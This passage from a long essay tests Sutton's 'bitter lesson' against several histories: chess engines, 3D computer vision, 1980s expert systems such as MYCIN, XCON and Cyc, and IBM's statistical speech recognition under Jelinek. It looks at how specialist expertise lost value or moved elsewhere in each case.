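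Sutton had already conceded part of this when he wrote that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But he also lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, and he doesn't say how much structure is too much. The first reader to comment on Brooks's post wrote that good built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and added that it is not at all obvious how to find such knowledge. The rules of chess meet this standard, but a fixed bonus for keeping both bishops doesn't, because it is wrong in some positions.

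AlphaZero provides evidence for both sides. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero dropped this technique because chess has no such symmetry, and it still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, far less than DeepMind's strongest version. On the other hand, AlphaZero kept the convolutional design, which worked for chess even though Silver and colleagues considered it arguably less suited to a game where a queen can cross the board in one move.

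Stockfish supports "stops paying off" better than "gets in the way". Combining the old code with the network brought a gain at first, and the old code was still worth two points when the developers deleted it. But it had to be maintained, and it may have kept developers from trying other ideas. The removal note suggested that deleting it might lead someone to develop a faster, rougher network for certain positions, and Stockfish 16.1 came with a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided. This is one small case, but it is the kind of obstruction Sutton describes.

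Chess also shows how unclear the lesson's timescale is. In the first step of his argument, Sutton refers to a period slightly longer than a research project. But hand-written evaluation was part of the strongest conventional programs for the 23 years between Deep Blue's win and the network's arrival in Stockfish, long enough for most of a career. Sutton sets no deadline for the "long run", so a defender can always call a current success of domain knowledge short-term. This makes the lesson hard to refute and of little use for predicting when a particular skill will expire.

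### Whether the knowledge disappears or moves

Brooks mainly argues that the human contribution has only moved to other parts of the work. People still have to choose the network's design, set up its training, and collect and label the data. He cites a self-driving car network that misread a stop sign with bits of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red. A builder could program in a way to recognise colours under changing light, or could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn it. Brooks counts both as putting knowledge in, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to describe the second as learning without human help.

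People also choose what the system should aim for. In a board game the rules mostly determine the goal, but DeepMind still had to choose what to maximise. AlphaGo Zero maximised its chance of winning, while AlphaZero had to maximise the expected result because many chess games end in a draw. Outside games, no rulebook defines a good result, so builders have to work one out from star ratings or from people's preferences between answers.

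A defender of Sutton can accept nearly all of this, because Sutton's claim was about domain knowledge, and the results in these games support it. The knowledge that remains is of a different kind and applies more widely. The same network design and training choices worked for chess, shogi and Go, while Stockfish's pawn-structure terms applied only to chess.

Brooks's observation is the more useful of the two for judging the value of expertise, though. When the methods changed, skilled people were still needed, but they needed different skills, which did not help specialists in evaluation terms. Network design is now a craft in its own right, and by Sutton's reasoning it could also be displaced.

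### Tasks with few examples

Board games suit learning methods unusually well because a program can generate its own data. AlphaZero played around 60 million games against itself, according to Scientific American. Brooks points out that a person may need only a handful of examples to learn something that takes a network a great many, and concludes that something must be missing.

Domain knowledge stays useful longer where data are scarce. On the IMDB reviews, older classifiers with hand-chosen features remained competitive until developers began pretraining on unlabelled text, which was plentiful. So the bitter lesson may hold for a task with few examples once somebody finds a related task with many. Until then, a person with domain knowledge keeps an advantage, though nobody can predict for how long.

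Researchers are still having this argument about three-dimensional vision. In early 2026 the researcher Vincent Sitzmann argued that computer vision may stop being a separate subject and become part of systems trained to go straight from camera images to actions. He counted three-dimensional scene models among the hand-crafted representations Sutton warned against. Brown University's *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) is a reply from a laboratory that works on such models. Its main argument is that three-dimensional shape is a physical property that instruments can measure, unlike a grammar that linguists devised. Doctors, for example, treat a CT scan as raw data although a computer reconstructs it from X-rays. Once the measurements exist, general learning methods can work on them.

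The Brown researchers add that models seem to need less of such data to learn. They note that image generators train on billions of flat pictures, while TRELLIS, which generates three-dimensional objects, needed fewer than a million examples, and 150,000 scans were enough for a general-purpose CT model. These systems do different jobs, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the researchers say the advantage needs proper measurement. Two of the essay's other examples also benefited from earlier training on flat images.

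Both sides of this dispute accept the bitter lesson. They disagree about what counts as built-in knowledge and what counts as data, and Sutton's essay doesn't settle that question. He lists "space" and "objects" among the things not to build in, which favours Sitzmann, but he was writing about simple theories of space, not scans.

### Twenty years of vision abstracts

Sutton chose his four histories, so they can't show how often the pattern fails. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) studied one field more systematically. They took about 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and had three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, read each title and abstract. The models scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five scales, including learning over engineering, search over hand-made rules of thumb, and the ability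 to improve with more computation.

Scores for learning and for use of computation rose over the two decades, most sharply from 2015 to 2020, while the score for search did not rise in the same way. Papers with higher total scores tended to receive more citations, but the link was weak. It was strongest in 2015, when the total score accounted for 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale). In most years the score accounted for less than 10%, and in 2021 for almost none.

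This is weak evidence that the lesson is true. Abstracts show what researchers chose to emphasise, and citations show what other researchers found worth mentioning. Both measures would also rise if the field had taken up learning methods for bad reasons. Testing the lesson would require comparing the results of the two approaches as computation grew, and the study does not measure performance.

The scoring also comes close to assuming its conclusion. Yousefi and Collins explained Sutton's thesis to the models in the instructions, and listed deep learning as a sign of a high score and hand-crafted features as a sign of a low one. A rise in the scores therefore largely reflects a rise in the number of deep learning papers, which nobody doubted. They acknowledge that they had no human ratings to check against. The three models agreed moderately well on four of the scales and hardly at all on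 the fifth, fundamental principles, and agreement between similar models may only mean that they share the same habits. In a worked example, the paper that introduced the transformer gets 8 out of 10 for search on the grounds that attention "can be considered a form of search over heuristics", a description few researchers would use.

The scores are better evidence of what vision researchers were working on, and therefore of when hand-made features lost their use in research. If they are read that way, the change was fastest three to eight years after the field suddenly turned to neural networks in 2012.

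## Expert systems and the people who wrote their rules

Sutton's four histories leave out expert systems, the AI that companies were buying in the 1980s. These programs gave specialist advice, such as which antibiotic to prescribe, by applying rules that their builders had collected from specialists. The builders called themselves knowledge engineers. Demand for their work collapsed between about 1987 and 1993, before any learning method could do what their systems did.

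### How rules lead to a conclusion

An expert system had two main parts. Its knowledge base held facts and rules about one subject, and its inference engine was a general program for applying them. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the team behind MYCIN, a medical system at Stanford University, gives the usual form of a rule as "if A and B, then C". The conclusion of one rule can meet the condition of another, so rules link into chains. Here are two simplified rules about meningitis, an infection around the brain:

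- Rule 1: If the patient had a headache for a week or more before coming to hospital, then there is evidence that the meningitis is tuberculous.
- Rule 2: If there is evidence that the meningitis is tuberculous, then recommend drugs that act against tuberculosis.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, in this case choosing drugs. Rule 2 can recommend drugs, but the program must first establish whether the meningitis is tuberculous. Rule 1 could establish that, but it depends on how long the headache has lasted. No rule supplies that information, so the program asks the doctor. If the answer is eight days, rule 1 applies, then rule 2, and the program recommends the drugs. It could also show the doctor the chain of rules to justify its recommendation. The real MYCIN had many more rules about meningitis and weighed the evidence for several causes at once.

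An inference engine can also run forwards, starting from the known facts and applying whatever rules match them. XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), worked this way. It stored the customer's order and the partly finished layout in a working memory. At each step it looked for matching rules, applied one and updated the memory, typically for about 1,000 steps.

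### What a knowledge engineer did

*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the routine for writing an expert system's rules: interview specialists, draft rules, run them on test cases, trace each mistake to the rules that caused it, and ask the specialist what to change. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* gives a detailed account of doing this for XCON, which he called R1.

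DEC let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most machines it sold were one of a kind. Staff had to check every order for missing or incompatible parts, and several attempts to automate the job with ordinary programs had failed. McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, visited in December 1978. A DEC engineer who had already broken the job into subtasks explained them to him and gave him two manuals. After about three months' work, McDermott had a prototype with 250 rules that could handle simple orders.

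McDermott guessed that the program had about half the knowledge it needed. To get the rest, he ran orders through it and showed the results to DEC's experts. When one of them found a mistake, the discussion usually brought up related situations, so a single mistake could lead to several new rules. By September 1979 the program had about 750 rules, more than McDermott had expected, because the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic job.

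Rules could conflict when more than one matched at the same moment. OPS, the language McDermott used, settled many of these conflicts by applying the rule that took more of the facts into account, so an engineer could often handle an exception by adding a more specific rule without changing the general one. Disagreements between specialists were harder to settle. In a test of MYCIN, four of eight specialists treated a patient with penicillin alone, and the other four considered that unacceptable without a second drug. A rule-writer has to side with one group or find a condition that explains the difference.

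The bottleneck in building expert systems was knowledge acquisition, the builders' term for getting knowledge out of people and into rules. Experts gave McDermott much of what he needed only when they looked at a wrong answer, so faster computers would have helped little. Collecting plain facts was also slow, because DEC had no single source for the eight to ten that XCON needed about each of 420 components. Compiling them took another three months of someone's time.

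The bottleneck also hurt companies that sold "shells", which were inference engines with an empty knowledge base. MYCIN's builders had made one by removing the medical rules from MYCIN. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026), which compares the expert-systems boom with the present one, argues that shells were not a viable business because most of the cost lay in filling them. Customers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge for their industry.

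### MYCIN against the doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports one of the more careful tests of an expert system. A doctor who didn't know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists and three less experienced people each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one prescriber was a program.

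| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 |
|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) |
| Five Stanford specialists | 34 to 50 (average 55.5%) |
| Trainee specialist in infectious disease | 48 (60%) |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) |
| Junior hospital doctor | 36 (45%) |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) |

MYCIN scored highest, but it was only two ratings ahead of the best specialist, which is too close to show that it was better. The differences among all ten prescribers were statistically significant, but the group included a student, so this is little evidence of a difference between MYCIN and the specialists. There is better evidence that MYCIN was about as good as specialists at choosing drugs from a written summary. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number.

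MYCIN was still never used routinely in hospitals. The 1979 evaluation left open whether doctors would accept it, what it would cost and who would be legally responsible. Senator thinks medical systems of this kind didn't help doctors much even when they worked, because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job. MYCIN therefore captured expertise well, but hardly anyone used that expertise in the form of a program.

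### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Before XCON went into daily use in January 1980, DEC had six experts check its work on the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details that DEC's staff didn't normally work out. McDermott corrected the program after each batch of ten orders, so it improved during the test. DEC later claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

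XCON grew from about 1,000 rules when DEC's own staff took over maintenance to 2,500 by about 1984, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee. Wright (1993) reports estimates of up to 6,000 for later in the decade, and DEC's own estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. At that rate, a system of 6,000 rules would need about ten revised every working day. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who coined the term "knowledge engineering", maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a good professional, but XCON needed many more.

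DEC had expected to run XCON as Carnegie Mellon delivered it, but could not. Most of the people it assigned were engineers with no experience of AI, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain the system themselves. DEC then set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems and was rewriting XCON in a new rule language to make it easier to maintain.

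DEC kept changing its products, so a rule about a VAX computer might be out of date within a year or two. But knowing how to write and repair rules stayed useful for as long as the company ran the system. In the short run, the people who could rewrite the rules became more valuable because the rules went out of date so quickly.

### Cyc

Cyc was an attempt to go beyond narrow subjects by writing down common sense. Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford professor, began it in 1984 at a research consortium in Texas. He thought a program with enough everyday knowledge could learn the rest by reading. His team had to write down, for example, that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table (Lenat, 1995).

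Lenat expected Cyc to take about 2,000 person-years of work, and he got roughly that much. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at 2,000 person-years, $200 million and about 30 million assertions. Communications of the ACM gives 400 researchers and more than $500 million, but these may be figures for the whole consortium, which had about 400 staff. Cyc never became able to teach itself, partly because a single consistent knowledge base proved impossible to build.

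The project moved to a private company at the end of 1994 and found some customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes its work for banks on detecting insider trading. In one possible case, Cyc found from an organisational chart that two people had once sat next to each other, inferred that they knew each other, and flagged them.

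Of the three systems, Cyc comes closest to having been displaced by a more general method. Lenat argued that statements like the one about peanut butter rarely appear in print, because writers assume that everyone knows them. Large language models, trained mostly on text, now answer many questions that depend on such knowledge without anyone writing it down as rules. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, argued that getting machines to reason about common sense "still must be done", though he did not expect Cyc to replace language models. The models have improved a good deal since he wrote that. But Cyc had already been falling short of its goal for decades before they arrived.

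### What ended the boom

In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON) described to a conference panel a worst case in which start-ups would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He called this unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

Senator counted words in conference titles and found "expert" or "expert system" in the titles of eight papers at the first conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in 1980. From 1989 to 1996, expert systems no longer appeared in that conference's titles. They lasted longer at a separate conference for applications already in use, where "expert" appeared in 8 of 21 titles in 1991, 5 of 16 in 1994 and 1 of 17 in 1995. Titles follow fashion and these numbers are small, but they suggest that researchers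 moved away from the skill several years before companies stopped using it.

Senator lists mostly practical causes. Expert systems were unreliable at the edges of their subject, couldn't learn, and cost a lot to build and maintain. Communications of the ACM puts more weight on staffing. Companies that bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire another kind of scarce expert to maintain it, at wages the boom had pushed up, and few could afford a team like DEC's.

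Relational databases came out of industrial and academic laboratories at about the same time as expert systems, and start-ups with university connections sold both, yet Oracle became one of the world's most successful companies. Databases and expert system shells both arrived empty, but ordinary clerks could fill a database in the course of their work, while a shell needed a knowledge engineer.

None of this involved a better general method. Around 1990 many researchers turned to case-based reasoning, in which a program looks up similar past cases, but this also depended on recorded human experience. Statistical learning was only beginning to leave the laboratory, and no learning system could take a VAX order and lay out the cabinets. AT&T's configuration system of the early 1990s, which Wright describes, still relied on knowledge that people had written down, though more as product descriptions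 than as if-then rules.

The usual story fits the hardware much better than it fits the rules. Lisp was the main programming language of AI research, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. sold expensive workstations designed to run it. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo, which had far more customers and much lower prices, overtook them. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* refers to "the cheap computers that supplanted expert systems". Those computers supplanted the Lisp machines, but expert-system shells were also released for personal computers, so cheap hardware can't be what made the rules obsolete.

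XCON also supports part of Sutton's third step, that built-in knowledge eventually hinders progress, because the system became harder to change as it grew. But the difficulty came from constant changes to DEC's products, and no rival method was using the extra computation.

### What became of the skill

*AI memories*, a memoir by someone who worked with the vendors, says the market for expert systems was never very large, although Senator estimates investment at about $1 billion in 1985 alone. The best-known specialist firms shrank or were sold over many years. Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group were sold in the late 1990s, Teknowledge closed between 2007 and 2010, and Intellicorp sold its assets in 2019.

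Shells had little future as standalone products, but their technique survived inside other software. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products. NASA developed its own rule tool, CLIPS, in the mid-1980s, drawing on one of Inference's products. Business-rule engines, which insurers and banks use to apply conditions such as who qualifies for a loan, work on the same if-then principle. Few users of these products would call them AI, which fits the title of Phillips's (1999) thesis on the period's start-ups, *If It Works, It's Not AI*.

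Ontologies, which formally define the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate, also outlived the boom. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would supply a standard one for everyday life. The description language behind AT&T's system belonged to a family that later gave rise to OWL, a standard for publishing ontologies on the web. There was therefore still demand for people who could define categories carefully, though much less than the boom had promised.

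Demand for expertise in Lisp machines almost disappeared once the machines stopped selling. Lisp itself kept a niche, and LispWorks' *Uncertain Reasoning* (2005), a page from the user guide to a Lisp toolkit for writing rules, lists a book about MYCIN. Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for many years, co-wrote a Lisp textbook in 1981 and published introductions to C, C++, Java and Smalltalk in the 1990s. His knowledge of how to program and teach evidently carried over to other languages.

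The careers of ordinary knowledge engineers are much less well documented. Carli Scott, the MYCIN project's first full-time employee, co-wrote *A Practical Guide to Knowledge Acquisition*, which came out in 1991, as the market was collapsing. The interviewing methods it taught did not depend on any particular rule language. In 2016 Cyc's staff were still interviewing specialists and reading a customer's documents before they put the system to work.

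## IBM's speech recognition and the line about firing linguists

Expert systems lost their market before any other method could do their job. In speech recognition, a more general method did the job better and displaced people who were then working on the same problem. The best-known account of this is Frederick Jelinek's joke that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Jelinek took charge of IBM's speech recognition group in 1972 and stayed at the company until 1993. He did say something close to that, but he also said he never fired a linguist, and the year before the joke his group had paid linguists at an English university for a large piece of work.

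Jelinek writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM became interested in speech because it worried that computers would soon be fast enough for everybody and nobody would buy better ones. Someone suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing. Managers assumed that the new group would need linguists and temporarily transferred three to it, Fred Damerau, Stan Petrick and Jane Robinson. Most of the rest came from computer science, and only four members knew anything about speech. Jelinek himself was an information theorist, a specialist in the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. He had once wanted to switch to linguistics and took a job at Cornell University because a linguist there, Charles Hockett, offered to work with him, but Hockett had taken up composing operas by the time Jelinek arrived.

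### Rules and templates

In 1971 ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, started a six-year project on understanding speech. Most of its teams used hand-written rules and templates, which are stored patterns of how words sound. Since nobody says a word at exactly the same speed twice, a technique called dynamic time warping stretches and squeezes the new sound to match the template as closely as possible. The rules covered what specialists knew about speech sounds and grammar. Jelinek et al. describe grammarians refining such rules based on the errors the rules made, much as knowledge engineers did, typically over several years.

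Huckvale (1996), in *Learning from the experience of building automatic speech recognition systems*, explains that phonetic rules were weak because they depended on yes-or-no answers from detectors that were often wrong. Even a detector for voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that distinguishes "b" from "p", was right only about 95% of the time, and detectors for finer distinctions did worse. If a word took eight decisions at 95% accuracy, all eight would be right only 66% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Speakers also leave out expected features.

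Statistical recognisers kept a probability for each possible sound and settled on one only when they chose the words. According to Huckvale, the best systems identified only about 70% of individual sounds correctly but could still get most of the words right. He contrasts recognisers built on linguistic knowledge, which had 15% word accuracy, with a 1995 statistical system that got over 90% on a vocabulary of 64,000 words. He doesn't say which systems scored 15% or on what test, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

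The ARPA project also included a statistical system, Dragon, built by Jim and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. Jelinek thought it was clearly the best of the project's recognisers, though he was hardly neutral, since he used the same method and later persuaded IBM to hire both Bakers. IBM sent people to the project's meetings but did not compete.

### Working back from the sound to the words

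IBM's group treated a spoken sentence as a message that had come down a noisy line, which information theorists call a noisy channel. The speaker chooses a string of words, *W*. The voice, the room and the microphone turn it into a sound signal, *A*, and the recogniser has to work out *W* from *A*. Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written their doctoral theses in information theory, and Jelinek thought it no wonder that they hit on the idea immediately.

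The best guess is the *W* with the highest probability given *A*. Nobody can estimate that directly, because almost every recording is new. Bayes' rule, which also underlies the Naive Bayes classifier for film reviews, turns the problem around:

P(*W* | *A*) = P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*) / P(*A*)

P(*A*) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the recogniser can ignore it and look for the *W* that maximises

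P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*)

The first factor, the acoustic model, gives the probability that these words would produce this sound. The second, the language model, gives the probability that anyone would say these words. IBM's group coined both terms. A builder can estimate the acoustic model from recordings and the language model from text alone, which is much easier to collect.

### Hidden Markov models for the sound

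The program first cut the sound into slices a hundredth of a second long. It labelled each slice with the nearest of 200 typical sounds, which it had picked out automatically from a sample of speech, so one second of speech became a string of 100 labels.

To get the probability of such a string, the group used a hidden Markov model, which is a chain of states. Every hundredth of a second, the model produces one of the 200 symbols, then either stays in the same state or moves to another. One set of probabilities governs the symbols and another governs the moves. The states are "hidden" because the recogniser receives only the symbols. A state with a 0.8 chance of staying put lasts five hundredths of a second on average, but it can easily last two or twelve, so the same model works for quick and slow speakers. P(*A* | *W*) is the sum of the probabilities of producing the string along each possible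 path through the states.

A training program sets these probabilities, rather than a person. It starts with rough values, uses them to estimate which state the model was probably in at each moment of some recordings whose words are known, resets the probabilities to match those estimates, and repeats.

Linguistic knowledge shaped the structure of the models. IBM built the model of each word by joining smaller models, one for each phone (a basic speech sound), in the order given by a pronunciation lexicon, such as T, EI, B, L for "table". Later the group gave each phone different models depending on the sounds before and after it. With about 50 phones, that makes 125,000 possible models, too many to train, so another program grouped the contexts that had similar effects. Phoneticians already knew that neighbouring sounds affect each other, but IBM now used data to determine which neighbours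 mattered.

### Trigrams for the words

For their first task, the IBM researchers avoided the question of how English works by reading out sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Since they had written the grammar, they knew P(*W*) exactly.

In about 1978 they moved on to real sentences from IBM's internal letters, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. This required them to estimate P(*W*), and they thought the right approach must involve English grammar. Petrick, one of the linguists on loan, had told them, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar." He never did, and the phrase became a standing joke in the group. John Cocke, an IBM computer designer, suggested trigrams instead. A trigram model estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it, using counts from a large text.

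The difficulty is that most perfectly good trigrams never occur in the text, however large it is. A model that used the raw frequencies would give them a probability of zero, and the recogniser would then be bound to get them wrong no matter how clearly the speaker said them. IBM's first remedy was interpolation, which mixes the trigram frequency with the frequencies of shorter sequences:

P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) = λ₃ f(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂) + λ₂ f(*w*₃ | *w*₂) + λ₁ f(*w*₃)

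Here f is a frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. The builder has to estimate the weights on text kept out of the counts. Every trigram in the counted text has occurred at least once, so the best weights for that text would put all the weight on the trigram frequency, and trigrams missing from it would again get a probability of zero.

In an example with invented numbers, the text is 10,000 words of office letters, in which "will you" occurs 20 times and "you" 100 times. The speaker says "will you write", and the weights λ₃, λ₂ and λ₁ are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

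| | "write" | "right" | "ride" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count after "will you" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count after "you" | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Count in the whole text | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Language model | 0.0121 | 0.0003 | 0.0030 |
| Acoustic model | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Product | 0.00024 | 0.000006 | 0.00009 |

The language model gives "write" a probability of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 4/100 + 0.1 × 10/10,000 = 0.0121. "Right" sounds identical and is three times as common in the text, but it never follows "you", so its probability is 40 times lower. "Ride" fits the sound better than "write", but the program still chooses "write". A linguist could explain the result by saying that "will you" needs a verb, but the program has no category for verbs.

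The real recogniser did this for whole sentences, and with 5,000 words there are about 10³⁷ possible ten-word sentences. To avoid trying them all, the group used a method from information theory that Andrew Viterbi published in 1967. Bahl later wrote a better search, inspired by an algorithm for decoding messages that Jelinek had published in 1969. By 1984 the system, called Tangora after a champion typist, worked at close to the speed of speech, although speakers first had to train it to their voices and had to pause between words.

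A language model can easily outweigh the evidence from the input. Brown and Mercer (2013), in *Twenty Years of Bitext*, describe a spelling corrector that the group built on the same principle, using Canadian parliamentary debates as its text. During a demonstration to IBM's management, a colleague typed gibberish, and the corrector turned it into "Politics costs Canada more than bear hunting".

### Perplexity

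A recogniser's accuracy means little without some measure of how hard its task was. ARPA's teams used the branching factor, the average number of words that the grammar allowed next. Jelinek called this a false measure, and his group replaced it with perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ P log₂ P

H is the entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Jelinek's printed formula uses the entropy of a whole sentence, but his figures only make sense per word, since his grammar could generate far more than seven sentences. If the next word is always one of eight equally likely words, H is 3 and the perplexity is 8, the same as the branching factor. The two measures differ when the choice is uneven. If only one word can come next half the time and any of 15 can the other half, the branching factor is still 8, but H is about 1.95 and the perplexity only 3.9.

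Jelinek puts the perplexity of IBM's artificial grammar at about 7 and that of ARPA's at 2. ARPA's sentences were questions about ships, such as "How many ships were in Galveston May 3rd?" Over ten words, a perplexity of 2 is like choosing among 1,024 equally likely sentences, and a perplexity of 7 is like choosing among 282 million. The ARPA project declared itself a success because it had met its goals, but Jelinek argues that the goals were easy. However, he was comparing his own project with a rival's, more than thirty years later. Perplexity also doesn't account for how alike the words sound.

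Perplexity has lasted much longer than the recognisers it was designed for, and builders still use it to compare language models.

The group's way of measuring progress also lasted. In the obituary *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman recalls a 1969 letter in which John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, complained that people working on speech recognition learned nothing from their work. Pierce wrote that they would build an elaborate system on an untested idea, see it fail for obscure reasons, and be left with "an experience, not an experiment". Hands-on expertise of this kind had little value because nobody else could use it. Jelinek's group instead compared methods on the same training and test data with an automatic score. From 1986, a new speech programme at DARPA (formerly ARPA) used the same approach for competitions between research groups, though some participants felt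 they were back in kindergarten. Liberman credits the approach with letting many small improvements accumulate over decades.

### What Jelinek said

The popular wording is "Every time I fire a linguist, the performance of the speech recognizer goes up", as in Inventaire's *Frederick Jelinek*. The National Academy of Engineering's *Frederick Jelinek 1932-2010* (2011) adds that "my payroll goes down" as well. Two computational linguists from Prague, replying in 2007 to Jelinek's own account, gave a plainer version: "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." This is probably closest to what he said, because they were answering him directly and leaving out the speech recognizer fits the occasion better.

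The occasion was a talk on judging the quality of grammars. Jelinek's reference to it gives the year as 1998, but that must be a misprint for 1988, because it places the talk at a workshop on evaluating language-processing systems in Wayne, Pennsylvania, which took place on 7–9 December 1988. By 1998 he had been at Johns Hopkins University for five years. Palmer and Finin (1989), in *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, report that about fifty people came and that Jelinek opened the second day with a method for testing parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

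In 2005 Jelinek acknowledged making the joke but said he had never fired anyone. According to his 2009 account, the three linguists were on loan and returned to their own department at about the time the Bakers arrived. That was at least ten years before the talk in Wayne. The 2009 account doesn't report any test of the joke's literal claim, such as running the same recogniser with probabilities set by a linguist and with probabilities estimated from data. The evidence that estimation worked better comes from the results of whole systems, which differed in many other ways.

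The word "linguist" in the joke could refer to different kinds of people. Wilks (1993), who worked on machine translation by other methods, resented IBM's habit of using it for everyone the group was against. He distinguished linguistic theory in Noam Chomsky's sense, which aims only to explain language, from practical work on systems that have to cope with errors and non-standard speech. Like IBM, Wilks and others who did practical work had objected to Chomskyan theory because its followers did not care whether a translation system worked.

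### What the recogniser could use

Jelinek explained in 2005 that his group had not found an efficient way to put linguistics into its system. He didn't claim that the linguistics was wrong. Palmer and Finin, who were outside his camp, described the same difficulty. They wrote that linguistic theory had very little to offer on meaning and context, and that even its fairly rigorous account of sentence structure offered little guidance on how to compute that structure efficiently. A 1989 test of message-reading systems also showed why robustness mattered so much, since a system that handled 60% of linguistic phenomena reliably could outscore one that handled 80% only under ideal conditions.

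The group tried using the parts of speech of the preceding words to improve its predictions of the next one, but this didn't help. But the method that Bahl and Robert Mercer developed in 1976 for labelling parts of speech spread widely in language processing. The group also tried several language models based on decision trees, which sort contexts by a series of questions. These improved on trigrams, but not by enough to justify the complication, especially once the internet supplied enormous amounts of text. Jelinek says that he and his colleagues remained "sure" that some grammatical approach would beat trigrams.

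In 1987 Jelinek's group at IBM decided to learn the grammar from examples. They needed a treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammatical structure marked. Geoffrey Leech and Geoffrey Sampson had supervised a small hand-made one at Lancaster University, and IBM commissioned a much larger one from the same university. The group was willing to give up some quality for quantity, and thought that intelligent native speakers should do the marking instead of linguists, because their errors would cancel out. That holds only for random errors, and if all the annotators made the same mistake, it would end up in the grammar. Jelinek says the work was done by "Lancaster housewives led by a high school drop-out".

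When Jelinek joked about firing linguists, IBM was already paying for a grammatical description of English larger than any team of rule-writers could have produced. At the Wayne workshop, he set out guidelines for testing parsers against sentences with known structures. Palmer and Finin report that a new treebank project at the University of Pennsylvania followed many of them. IBM later worked with the university to build SPATTER, a parser that learned from sentences with known structures.

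The treebank shows fairly exactly which part of the linguists' expertise lost its use. Somebody still had to decide what the parts of a sentence are, how to mark them consistently and what to do with awkward cases, and linguists knew how. They no longer had to write the rules for combining the parts or decide which rule should apply when two conflicted, because the program now learned this from the examples. For a linguist who had spent years refining one grammar, most of the knowledge specific to it was no longer useful. There was also less of the remaining work to do, since many laboratories could use the same marking scheme.

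### Finding the text

The new method created a different kind of expertise, largely in finding text a computer could read. Brown and Mercer recall that the group first wanted English with a vocabulary of only a thousand words. IBM's manuals used too many different words, and so did the Voice of America's broadcasts in Basic English, which officially had a vocabulary of 850 words. Two typists then copied out about a million words of children's books, but the vocabulary was still too large. Damerau, one of the three linguists on loan, solved the problem. He knew that the US patent office had computerised its patents on lasers, and from these the group got a million and a half words of text within a thousand-word vocabulary.

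Later the group wanted as much text as it could get. Its largest collection came from the government's long antitrust case against IBM, for which the company had hundreds of operators type up the depositions, about 100 million words. An oil company that didn't want to hand over whole documents agreed to supply every run of eleven words, sorted alphabetically. Mercer had persuaded the company to let him compress the data however he liked, and because nearly all the runs were unique, the group could reconstruct the documents. Cocke tested a new collection by asking whether it contained "hacksaw" and "pickle". Collecting and judging text also took skill, and nobody's training in linguistics or information theory had covered it.

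### Where the people went

Working in the group doesn't seem to have hurt the three linguists' careers. *Jane J. Robinson* (Zwicky, 2015) reproduces an obituary that credits Robinson with major contributions to research on translation, language and speech at the RAND Corporation and IBM. Other specialists in grammar changed sides. In Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*, Bob Moore recalls hearing Jelinek speak in 1984 and being sure that his approach could not possibly be useful. About five years later, Moore began meeting Jelinek regularly at DARPA's workshops and gradually came to appreciate the statistical approach. His knowledge of formal grammar had led him to misjudge the approach in 1984, but it didn't stop him from learning it later.

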